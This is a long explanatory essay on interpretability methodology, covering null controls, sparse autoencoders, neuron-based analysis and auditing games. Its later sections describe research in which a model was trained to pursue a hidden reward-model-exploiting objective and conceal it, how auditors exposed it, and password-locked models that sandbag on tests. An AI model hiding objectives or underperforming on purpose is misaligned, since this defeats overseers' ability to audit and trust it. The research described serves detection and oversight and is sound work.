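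Random rotations can reveal that a measure has little to do with the claim it is meant to support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of proposed mappings from one language model's activations to another's. The researchers accepted a mapping if it predicted the second model's activations well or if a popular similarity score was high. Adding a random rotation to the mapping ruined the predictions but left the similarity score unchanged, because the score compares the two sets of activations and ignores the mapping. The test accepted 12 of 20 meaningless mappings. When the researchers changed one model's activations and checked whether the mapping carried the effect over to the other, every meaningless mapping failed.

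A null model can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physical equations. The concepts it looked for varied smoothly across space, and shuffling their values destroyed this smoothness, so every concept easily beat its shuffled version, whether or not the network had learned it. (Shuffling the yeast data had a similar weakness.) The paper instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null models, and counted a result only if it beat 95% of them.

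*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two nulls for claims that a direction in a model's activations affects its output. The first is a random direction drawn to match how the model's real activations vary, which tests whether any typical direction would have the effect. The second comes from running the full fitting procedure on shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure alone could produce the effect. In that study, the second null was stricter and more informative.

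### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of each. Some versions had entirely random weights, and one kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time the token appeared.

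They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. A language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability of rating a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1.

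For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many settings. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. Earlier research on one-layer transformers had found the same gap, so the problem was easy to miss until someone tried larger networks.

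The features of the untrained and trained networks differed more than their scores did. One feature from an untrained network was described as relating to written documents, such as academic papers and court documents. The passages that activated it most strongly mentioned abrasive papers, a proofreading service for papers, and the papers that a driver needs to carry. The feature responded to the word "papers" rather than to the concept in its description. In the trained network, a middle-layer feature responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

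Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if these layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. In the control, features became uninterpretable once a word no longer had a consistent embedding, which helps to explain the high scores. A random network can apparently preserve the identity of words well enough for an autoencoder to recover them, though the team left open whether it also makes the activations sparser. They claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders learn more from trained networks than from random ones.

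### Follow-ups in 2026

In a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stability of features does separate trained networks from random ones. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random start. About half of the features were stable, with a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and up to a tenth were unstable, with a close match in at most 5%. With a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable features damaged its predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Stability is therefore a useful extra check, but a stable feature can still have the wrong label.

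The other follow-up randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) started each direction in the dictionary at random and forced it to stay close to its starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on the interpretability of their features (0.87 against 0.90), probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

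These directions were only partly random, because training could change them as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, where 1 means an identical direction. A direction can meet that rule and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two unrelated directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. When the team froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with about 0.73 for ordinary autoencoders. The fully frozen versions still did surprisingly well at probing, which supports the team's view that the results reveal flaws in the measures and don't settle how good autoencoders are.

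A measure can reject every null and still be weak evidence for a feature's label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented where the feature was active. None of 16 artificial features, such as random directions, passed the paper's threshold. The researchers then removed each of the highest-scoring real features while the model read new text, and checked whether this worsened the model's prediction of the labelled token more than its predictions of other tokens. It did for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The labels were clearly informative, but more than half lacked this causal support. The true share of good labels may be higher, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing feature, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

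### Knockoffs

A researcher can't tell from comparing whole networks which of an autoencoder's thousands of features to trust. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) adapted a statistical method that controls the false discovery rate by giving each feature a fake competitor, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the researcher creates it without using the labels, so it adds no information about them.

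Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and made a knockoff of each, then trained a single classifier to predict the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences from all 1,024 features and knockoffs. Each feature's score, W, is the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.

If a feature has nothing to do with sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff by a given margin as to win by it. The number of features that lose by at least t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features win by at least t. For a target rate q, the researcher chooses the smallest t for which

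(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have lost by that margin, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

Making valid knockoffs requires knowing how the features vary together. Enkhbayar modelled them with a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious, but a feature can fail the test because its effect is small or because another feature carries the same information.

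Even with better statistics, a researcher who wants to say that the network learned the features needs random networks for comparison. Knockoffs control false claims that a feature is associated with the labels, but a random BERT's activations are associated with sentiment too, so features from a random network could pass.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

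- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the particular sample, random start or settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests. The salmon's 16 voxels are an example.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This would happen if a researcher looked for a single direction when the network had arranged a property around a circle.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as they did in the tiny XOR networks.
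- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by presenting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The first experiment on random BERT had both estimation error and a mismatch. Corrections and repeated runs address estimation error. Comparing against random networks exposes many mismatches but helps little with non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest of the four problems. For example, the rival accounts of modular addition could all fit a trained network far better than a random one.

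Some researchers would answer that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many improvements, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, are already statistical remedies, introduced one method at a time. This reply is only partly convincing. The stability measure of Gerasimov and colleagues is a better method and succeeded where the older score failed, although the team needed a random network to show that it was better.

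Realists about mechanisms believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the aim of interpretability is to find it. The paper leaves room for this view, but points out that realists have the greatest need for evidence that rules out the alternatives, since someone who only wants a useful summary can accept several explanations.

Others think usefulness is the only test that matters, but a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead without a baseline, as the experiments on editing facts showed. A pragmatist could fairly reply that people should use partly random directions if they edit facts just as well. But then the success of the edits is no reason to believe the directions are the model's own concepts.

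### When a finding stops being exploratory

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses without testing them. For example, researchers didn't need to compare a network that does modular addition with 20 random networks before noticing waves in its activations. Bennett and colleagues similarly allow researchers studying brain scans to use a looser threshold to choose a region and then test it on separate data.

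However, nearly any interpretability paper could claim the exemption. McCann argues that a sceptical reader of a claim such as "this head is an induction head" can't tell whether the researcher found the mechanism or "fit a story to noise". A numerical pass mark like McCann's makes clear when a finding has been tested, but many papers present findings as established without reaching that point.

It is more practical to draw the line by what a paper claims and whether others are meant to rely on it. A researcher can report that a feature activates on the word "papers" in a certain collection of text, and offer this as a lead. The exemption no longer applies once the researcher writes that the model has learned a concept of written documents, or someone builds a monitor on that basis. In the untrained network that Heap and colleagues studied, a feature did activate on "papers", but the network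 had not learned a concept of written documents.

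## Sparse autoencoders: what years of work bought

A poor measure of progress can do more damage than a mislabelled feature, because it can misdirect many researchers for years rather than mislead the readers of one paper. Sparse autoencoders are a good case for judging how much effort interpretability researchers have wasted this way, because they took up much of the field's time from late 2023 and a leading team later published its reasons for cutting back its work on them.

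### The hope in 2023

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if few features are active at once, because they then seldom interfere. If this explanation is right, researchers can't find the features by reading neurons one at a time and must first recover the directions.

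A team at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer transformer and found many dictionary items that each seemed to have a single meaning. When the company announced the resulting paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". If that was right, researchers would eventually have a labelled dictionary for any model, which would make most other interpretability work easier.

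### What the training rewards

An autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a list f of item activations, none of them negative, and then into a reconstruction ĥ. In the simplest design, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) sets out,

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, c and D, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to one item. The aim is to minimise

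‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so minimising it preserves information. With this term alone, the autoencoder could use every item at once, which would explain nothing. The second term, the sparsity penalty, favours using few items, and λ sets how much reconstruction error can increase in exchange for switching one off. Penalising the number of active items would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, which makes training difficult, though some later designs manage it.

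Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity penalty depends on what an item means or how the network uses the information. Suppose a network represents "red" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), and every item's direction must have length one. A red square has the activation (1, 1). Two separate items reconstruct it perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. A single "red square" item along (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it perfectly, but its activation is 1.41, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. If red things are usually square, training may produce the combined item even though the network represents the two properties separately.

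### Measuring progress by reconstruction

After 2023, most researchers compared autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, usually measured as the average number of items active per token. They measured reconstruction error either directly or by replacing the original activation with its reconstruction ĥ and seeing how much worse the language model predicted text. They counted a new design as progress if it had less error with the same number of active items.

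The scores could make an autoencoder look much better than it was. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers replace a layer's activations with zeros, and is 2.2 when they use the autoencoder's reconstruction instead. The autoencoder has "recovered" 9.8 of the 10 points, or 98%. But the last few tenths of a point take the most computing power to gain in training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power was hard to do properly, and that researchers "just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

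Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones, also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of the four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The measure could even count an improvement as a step backwards. A penalty on the average number of active features doesn't distinguish ten features that are each active on half of all tokens from 5,000 that are each active on one token in a thousand. Both groups add five to the average. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that very frequent features often seemed uninterpretable, so they added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency. The ten frequent features then contribute 2.5 to the new term and the 5,000 rare ones only 0.005. This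 removed most of the frequent features, and the remaining ones were about as interpretable as before or better once the team weighted them by how often they were active. But reconstruction at a given sparsity got slightly worse. (Anthropic's tanh penalty had failed the other way, improving the trade-off while producing worse features.)

In December 2025, the DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made "significant tactical errors". They had shown that the method still worked on much larger models and had found designs with less error. But zero error was unrealistic, and they could not say what a smaller nonzero error meant or how small it had to be. They thought they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether autoencoders could make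 any activation readable.

### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) chose a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting from a chat model's activations that a user wants something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some test prompts used two jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training prompts. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

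The team expected the autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that reflects a coincidence in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do that.

The ordinary probes were nearly perfect. On the unfamiliar prompts, they had more than a 99.9% chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using roughly 5 to 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

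Another experiment suggested that the autoencoder's reconstructions were missing some of the necessary information. The team trained ordinary probes on the reconstructions instead of the real activations. Performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the retrained autoencoder. A reconstruction can therefore lose information that a probe needs for new cases even when it keeps everything the probe needs for familiar ones.

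The ordinary probe scored above 0.999, so no autoencoder could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The team had decided that nearly matching the probe in a different way would also count as success, but when the baseline is almost perfect, a test can more easily show that a method is bad than that it is good. The researchers also became less sure of their prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. Or the autoencoder may have learned the accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, in which case a small probe would not favor the real ones. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders for this task, but weaker evidence that they had failed to find the model's concepts.

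### One hundred and thirteen data sets

A single task might have suited the method badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, including spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 with nine billion weights and repeated the core ones on a Llama model.

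They asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help someone who already had five standard kinds of probe. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of data and scored it on another, so that trying many autoencoders would not inflate the score by chance.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes as an option slightly lowered the average score. The team had expected little benefit there, so they turned to conditions in which meaningful features should help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and gave up to half the examples the wrong label. The autoencoders did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these conditions. On eight tasks in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language,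 autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

The features' descriptions offered a partial explanation. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" relied on eight features, one of which was about materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the least relevant, the score on unfamiliar prompts rose by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another.

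Several early results had looked better for the autoencoders. For example, they seemed to have an advantage when the evidence was spread over many tokens, until the team compared them with a probe that could also use many tokens. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", and confirmation bias would normally have led them to stop looking for baselines at the first good result.

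### Unlearning, steering and the change of priority

Other teams reported similar disappointments. Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an attempt by Farrell and colleagues (2024) to remove knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the activations of related autoencoder features at set values, which worked less well than existing methods. Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result on steering.

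Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that their team was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. They called their own probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify the change. They made it because several independent projects had found no benefit, and the few successes against proper baselines were mostly on narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text). They reasoned that a convincing use would have been easier to find if autoencoders were a big step forward.

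They also had doubts about the method itself. Weak activations often made no sense, and a general feature could fail to activate where a more specific one activated instead. They suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, since that level of investment made most sense while the method might transform the rest of interpretability.

The team still considered autoencoders useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and wanted future research to look for the method's limits and fix them rather than improve reconstruction. They also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. Negative results from different teams are not fully independent evidence either, because the teams used many of the same public autoencoders, and a flaw in those would affect results across teams. The team was only deciding where its next months of work would do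 the most good, which required less evidence than judging the method as a whole.

### Finding what nobody had asked about

Sparse autoencoders were useful even in an experiment where they did worse than ordinary probes. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best autoencoder features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful prompt was an instruction, while the harmless collection included questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the ordinary probes would probably have learned the same accidental differences and done worse on new prompts.

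The best-known discovery is a set of features that distinguish names of people or things the model can recall facts about from names it can't, such as a famous athlete's name from an invented one. Nanda and several collaborators found them by searching an autoencoder's features. When they steered the model with these features, they could change whether it responded that it didn't know the answer.

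This link to refusal makes the finding more than a relabelled correlation. A researcher looking for directions that disrupt a model's refusals can find plenty, but this search made no reference to refusal, so the steering experiment was a separate check that the features could have failed. However, the researchers supplied the contrast between known and unknown names, and they could have trained a probe with the same labels. Nanda and colleagues value the work more as evidence that autoencoders help with discovery than for what it showed about invented answers. Researchers have also used autoencoders to uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model.

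Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general defence of sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative results concern tasks such as probing and steering, where the researcher already has a concept to detect or act on, and that the positive results concern the discovery of new concepts. In their view, failures at probing shouldn't deter researchers from using autoencoders to look for the unexpected. They suggest, for example, searching for unknown causes of bias in a model's outputs, or for properties of medical data that predict health.

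The distinction makes sense because a probe trained on labelled examples of harmful requests is fitted to that concept, and it would be surprising if a dictionary built without those labels detected such requests better. Franklin had defended microarrays on similar grounds, and by late 2025 the DeepMind team had come to much the same view.

But this defence was made after the failures and shaped to fit them, and discovery needs baselines as much as detection does. Kantamneni and colleagues found problems in data sets with fewer resources by training an ordinary probe, running it over a large general collection of text, and reading the passages that activated it most. The success stories also leave out searches that found nothing, so we can't tell from them how often an autoencoder finds something true and new.

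### Neurons again

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the curve photographs by hand six years earlier, questioned the reason for building autoencoders at all. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. The main example in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over a set of dog neurons, seemingly stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was apparently detecting a V shape they share.

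Cammarata also has preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model. The figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

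The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards all differ. For example, a neuron that responds positively to chess and negatively to cooking has two clean poles, but it is polysemantic under the older definition. The idea of offshoots also makes it easy to explain away a mixture, since an ingenious researcher can link almost any two things. An offshoot explanation is more convincing when the researcher has watched the neuron change during training, as Cammarata has in some cases. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01%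 of the best models' workings.

Cammarata's company, Goodfire, followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the second model is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, then in 1,000 ordinary passages it will find the one real case and raise about 50 false alarms. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

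Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92% of activations among the neurons they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mainly on a small share of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Within each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could follow a single prediction by reading that many neurons, even if each had an accurate label.

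Anthropic published its own study in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it was adding the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it would not count a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions.

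### Was the original motive wrong?

The motive for sparse autoencoders combined the claim that single neurons respond to unrelated things with the claim that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two. The first could be true without the second, for instance if a network represented two features along the two diagonals between two neurons' axes. The 2026 studies mostly concern the first claim. They make it much less likely that neurons in large modern models are unreadable, but those models could still have further features spread across many neurons.

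Small models may also differ from large ones. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat the neurons of a one-layer transformer as polysemantic, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had studied a one-layer transformer too. The mistake may have been to assume that its results would hold for large models. And the residual stream, where many researchers use autoencoders, has no neurons to read.

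The most damaging evidence against autoencoders comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed that circuits built from neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used a weaker neuron baseline. Kantamneni and Engels had encountered the same problem of weak baselines in probing.

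Neurons may have the same limits, though. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are already part of the model and, unlike an autoencoder, need no extra training, so even a small advantage would make them worth using.

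### Failed, or badly measured

Smith and colleagues' work on autoencoders was useful even though their prediction failed. They tested it against a strong baseline, and they and others changed their plans when it turned out to be wrong. Attempts to lower reconstruction error often succeeded, but the researchers could not tell whether this brought them closer to understanding a model, so neither good nor bad results gave them much reason to stop or change course.

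Better reconstruction might have led to better discoveries, but nobody checked, so bad measurement doesn't prove that the work was worthless. Researchers could test this by giving one group of investigators autoencoders from 2023 and another group autoencoders from 2025, without telling either group which version it has, and asking both to find properties that other researchers had planted in a model. If the group with the newer autoencoders found no more, two years of improved designs contributed very little. A third group could spend the same number of hours using neurons, probes and ordinary prompting. If it did equally well, the autoencoders would look like an expensive detour, as Cammarata believes they were.

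Comparing autoencoders with neurons using tools from 2026 would overstate the waste. Goodfire's descriptions came from AI agents that nobody had in 2023, so researchers who stayed with neurons then might have made little progress. It is fairer to judge the work by what people could have learned with the tools of the time. The clearest fault by that standard is the lack of comparisons with probes, because logistic regression, the main method that beat the autoencoders, is decades old. Researchers could have run a small comparison within months of *Towards Monosemanticity*, although supporters might have blamed a negative result on immature autoencoders.

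Even an uncertain early test would probably have been worth doing. Suppose 20 researchers plan to spend a year improving autoencoders, and a three-month project by one person has a 30% chance of persuading them to move half of that effort elsewhere. The project takes a quarter of a researcher-year and redirects an average of three researcher-years. It is worthwhile if the alternative work is even a tenth more valuable.

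## Auditing games: exploration scored against a known answer

Researchers can test how well an exploratory method works by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) and called it an auditing game. One team trained a version of Claude to pursue an objective and keep it secret. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the model however they liked.

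### Planting the objective

Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human judges. Reward models have systematic biases, and a chat model can learn to exploit them instead of being useful. Marks and colleagues gave their model the aim of exploiting these biases.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats it in a simplified form on Meta's Llama. The developers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places, and film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then trained it to act on most of these biases and to hide this. According to the documents, reward models also gave very low scores to responses that admitted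 such flaws in training, so concealment was part of the objective.

The developers left a few of the biases out of the later training. If the model exploited those too, it had probably learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The Llama copy passed this check, while a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did worse. The check matters because a game's answer key records what the trainers tried to teach, which may not be what the model learned.

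### What the four teams could use

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take human teams a few days.

Ordinary conversation revealed little because the developers had trained the model to conceal its secret, but they had trained only the assistant's side of the conversation. When researchers made the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this happened in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and in 11.4% when the model had to complete a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour. At 1.2%, 100 samples have a 70% chance of including at least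 one leak. Both methods failed almost completely on the Llama copy, so their success depends on how the developers trained the model to conceal the secret.

Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active when the original model was pursuing its objective, even on innocent questions. The Llama copy had a similar feature, which was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population or recommended a film. But in ordinary Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers who chose the feature also knew what they were looking for, and they say they can't tell whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

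The training data contained the invented documents, so a well-chosen search could lead almost directly to the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) later found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning when AI agents did the auditing. An objective that arose without being planted would probably have no documents describing it, so success through data search is a poor guide to how well auditors would find one.

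Four teams are too few to tell how much each of these methods helped. The winning teams had both weights and data. Only one team had neither, so its failure may partly reflect its members' skill or luck.

### Free investigation, fixed answer

An auditing game, unlike a prespecified test, doesn't require investigators to have a hypothesis until they submit one, because the organisers fixed the answer in advance. Investigators can follow hunches, change their minds and run hundreds of analyses without correcting for the number they run. A team that says the model exploits flaws in reward models is very unlikely to be right by luck, because it could have given so many other answers. A lucky guess becomes more likely if a team may submit many answers.

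The game also limits the damage from confirmation bias because, as in Wood's check on N-rays, the investigators' own impressions don't decide whether they are right. A team can still become attached to a wrong idea early on and interpret all the evidence to fit it, but it will then lose the game, whereas in ordinary interpretability research it might publish the idea as a finding.

The original game had no way to count false alarms. Every team investigated the same model and knew that something was wrong with it, so an auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model would have had an advantage. Companies also want to use audits as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Marks told VentureBeat that if the best investigators search a new model and find nothing, this gives some assurance that it has none. How much assurance depends on how often they find goals that are there. Suppose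 a model has a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and auditors find such goals 40% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still about 6%. If auditors find such goals 90% of the time, it falls to about 1%. Researchers can measure these rates only on planted goals, and natural ones may be harder to find.

### A chip with a known design

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, applies neuroscientists' methods to a system with a known answer. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out the few with faulty pictures, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

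Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran experiments of this kind on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Others had photographed the chip and mapped all its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate each of its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know that the chip works by repeatedly reading an instruction from memory, decoding it, and moving or combining numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard analyses of brain data would lead to anything like this description.

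| Analysis | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are needed for only one game | They do small general jobs, such as part of an addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have their own rhythms, as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
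| Predict one region's activity from another's past | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) does not affect the registers | It does |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little of how the chip processes information |

In the removal experiment, removing 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and removing another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing the other 385 stopped only one or two games, so these could be mistaken for "Donkey Kong transistors". An interpretability researcher who ablates attention heads on three tasks could make the same mistake.

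Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from a microprocessor to a brain. Brains are noisy, massively parallel and products of evolution, and their areas may be specialised in ways that make it more reasonable to ask what a single cell responds to. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences make the chip the easier case, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness, and no part that an experimenter can't reach. They also concede that starting up three games was a poor choice of behaviour. Removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

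Another weakness is that the chip study wasn't run as an auditing game. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, applied each analysis in its standard form, and judged for themselves that the results fell short of understanding. An investigator who found a transistor that seemed specific to Donkey Kong might have tested it on a fourth game and soon dropped the idea. The study is good evidence that these analyses can mislead someone who takes their output at face value. It doesn't measure, as auditing games do, what people would conclude after weeks of following up their own results.

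### Adding innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added models that were not sandbagging so that they could count false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at their full ability, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

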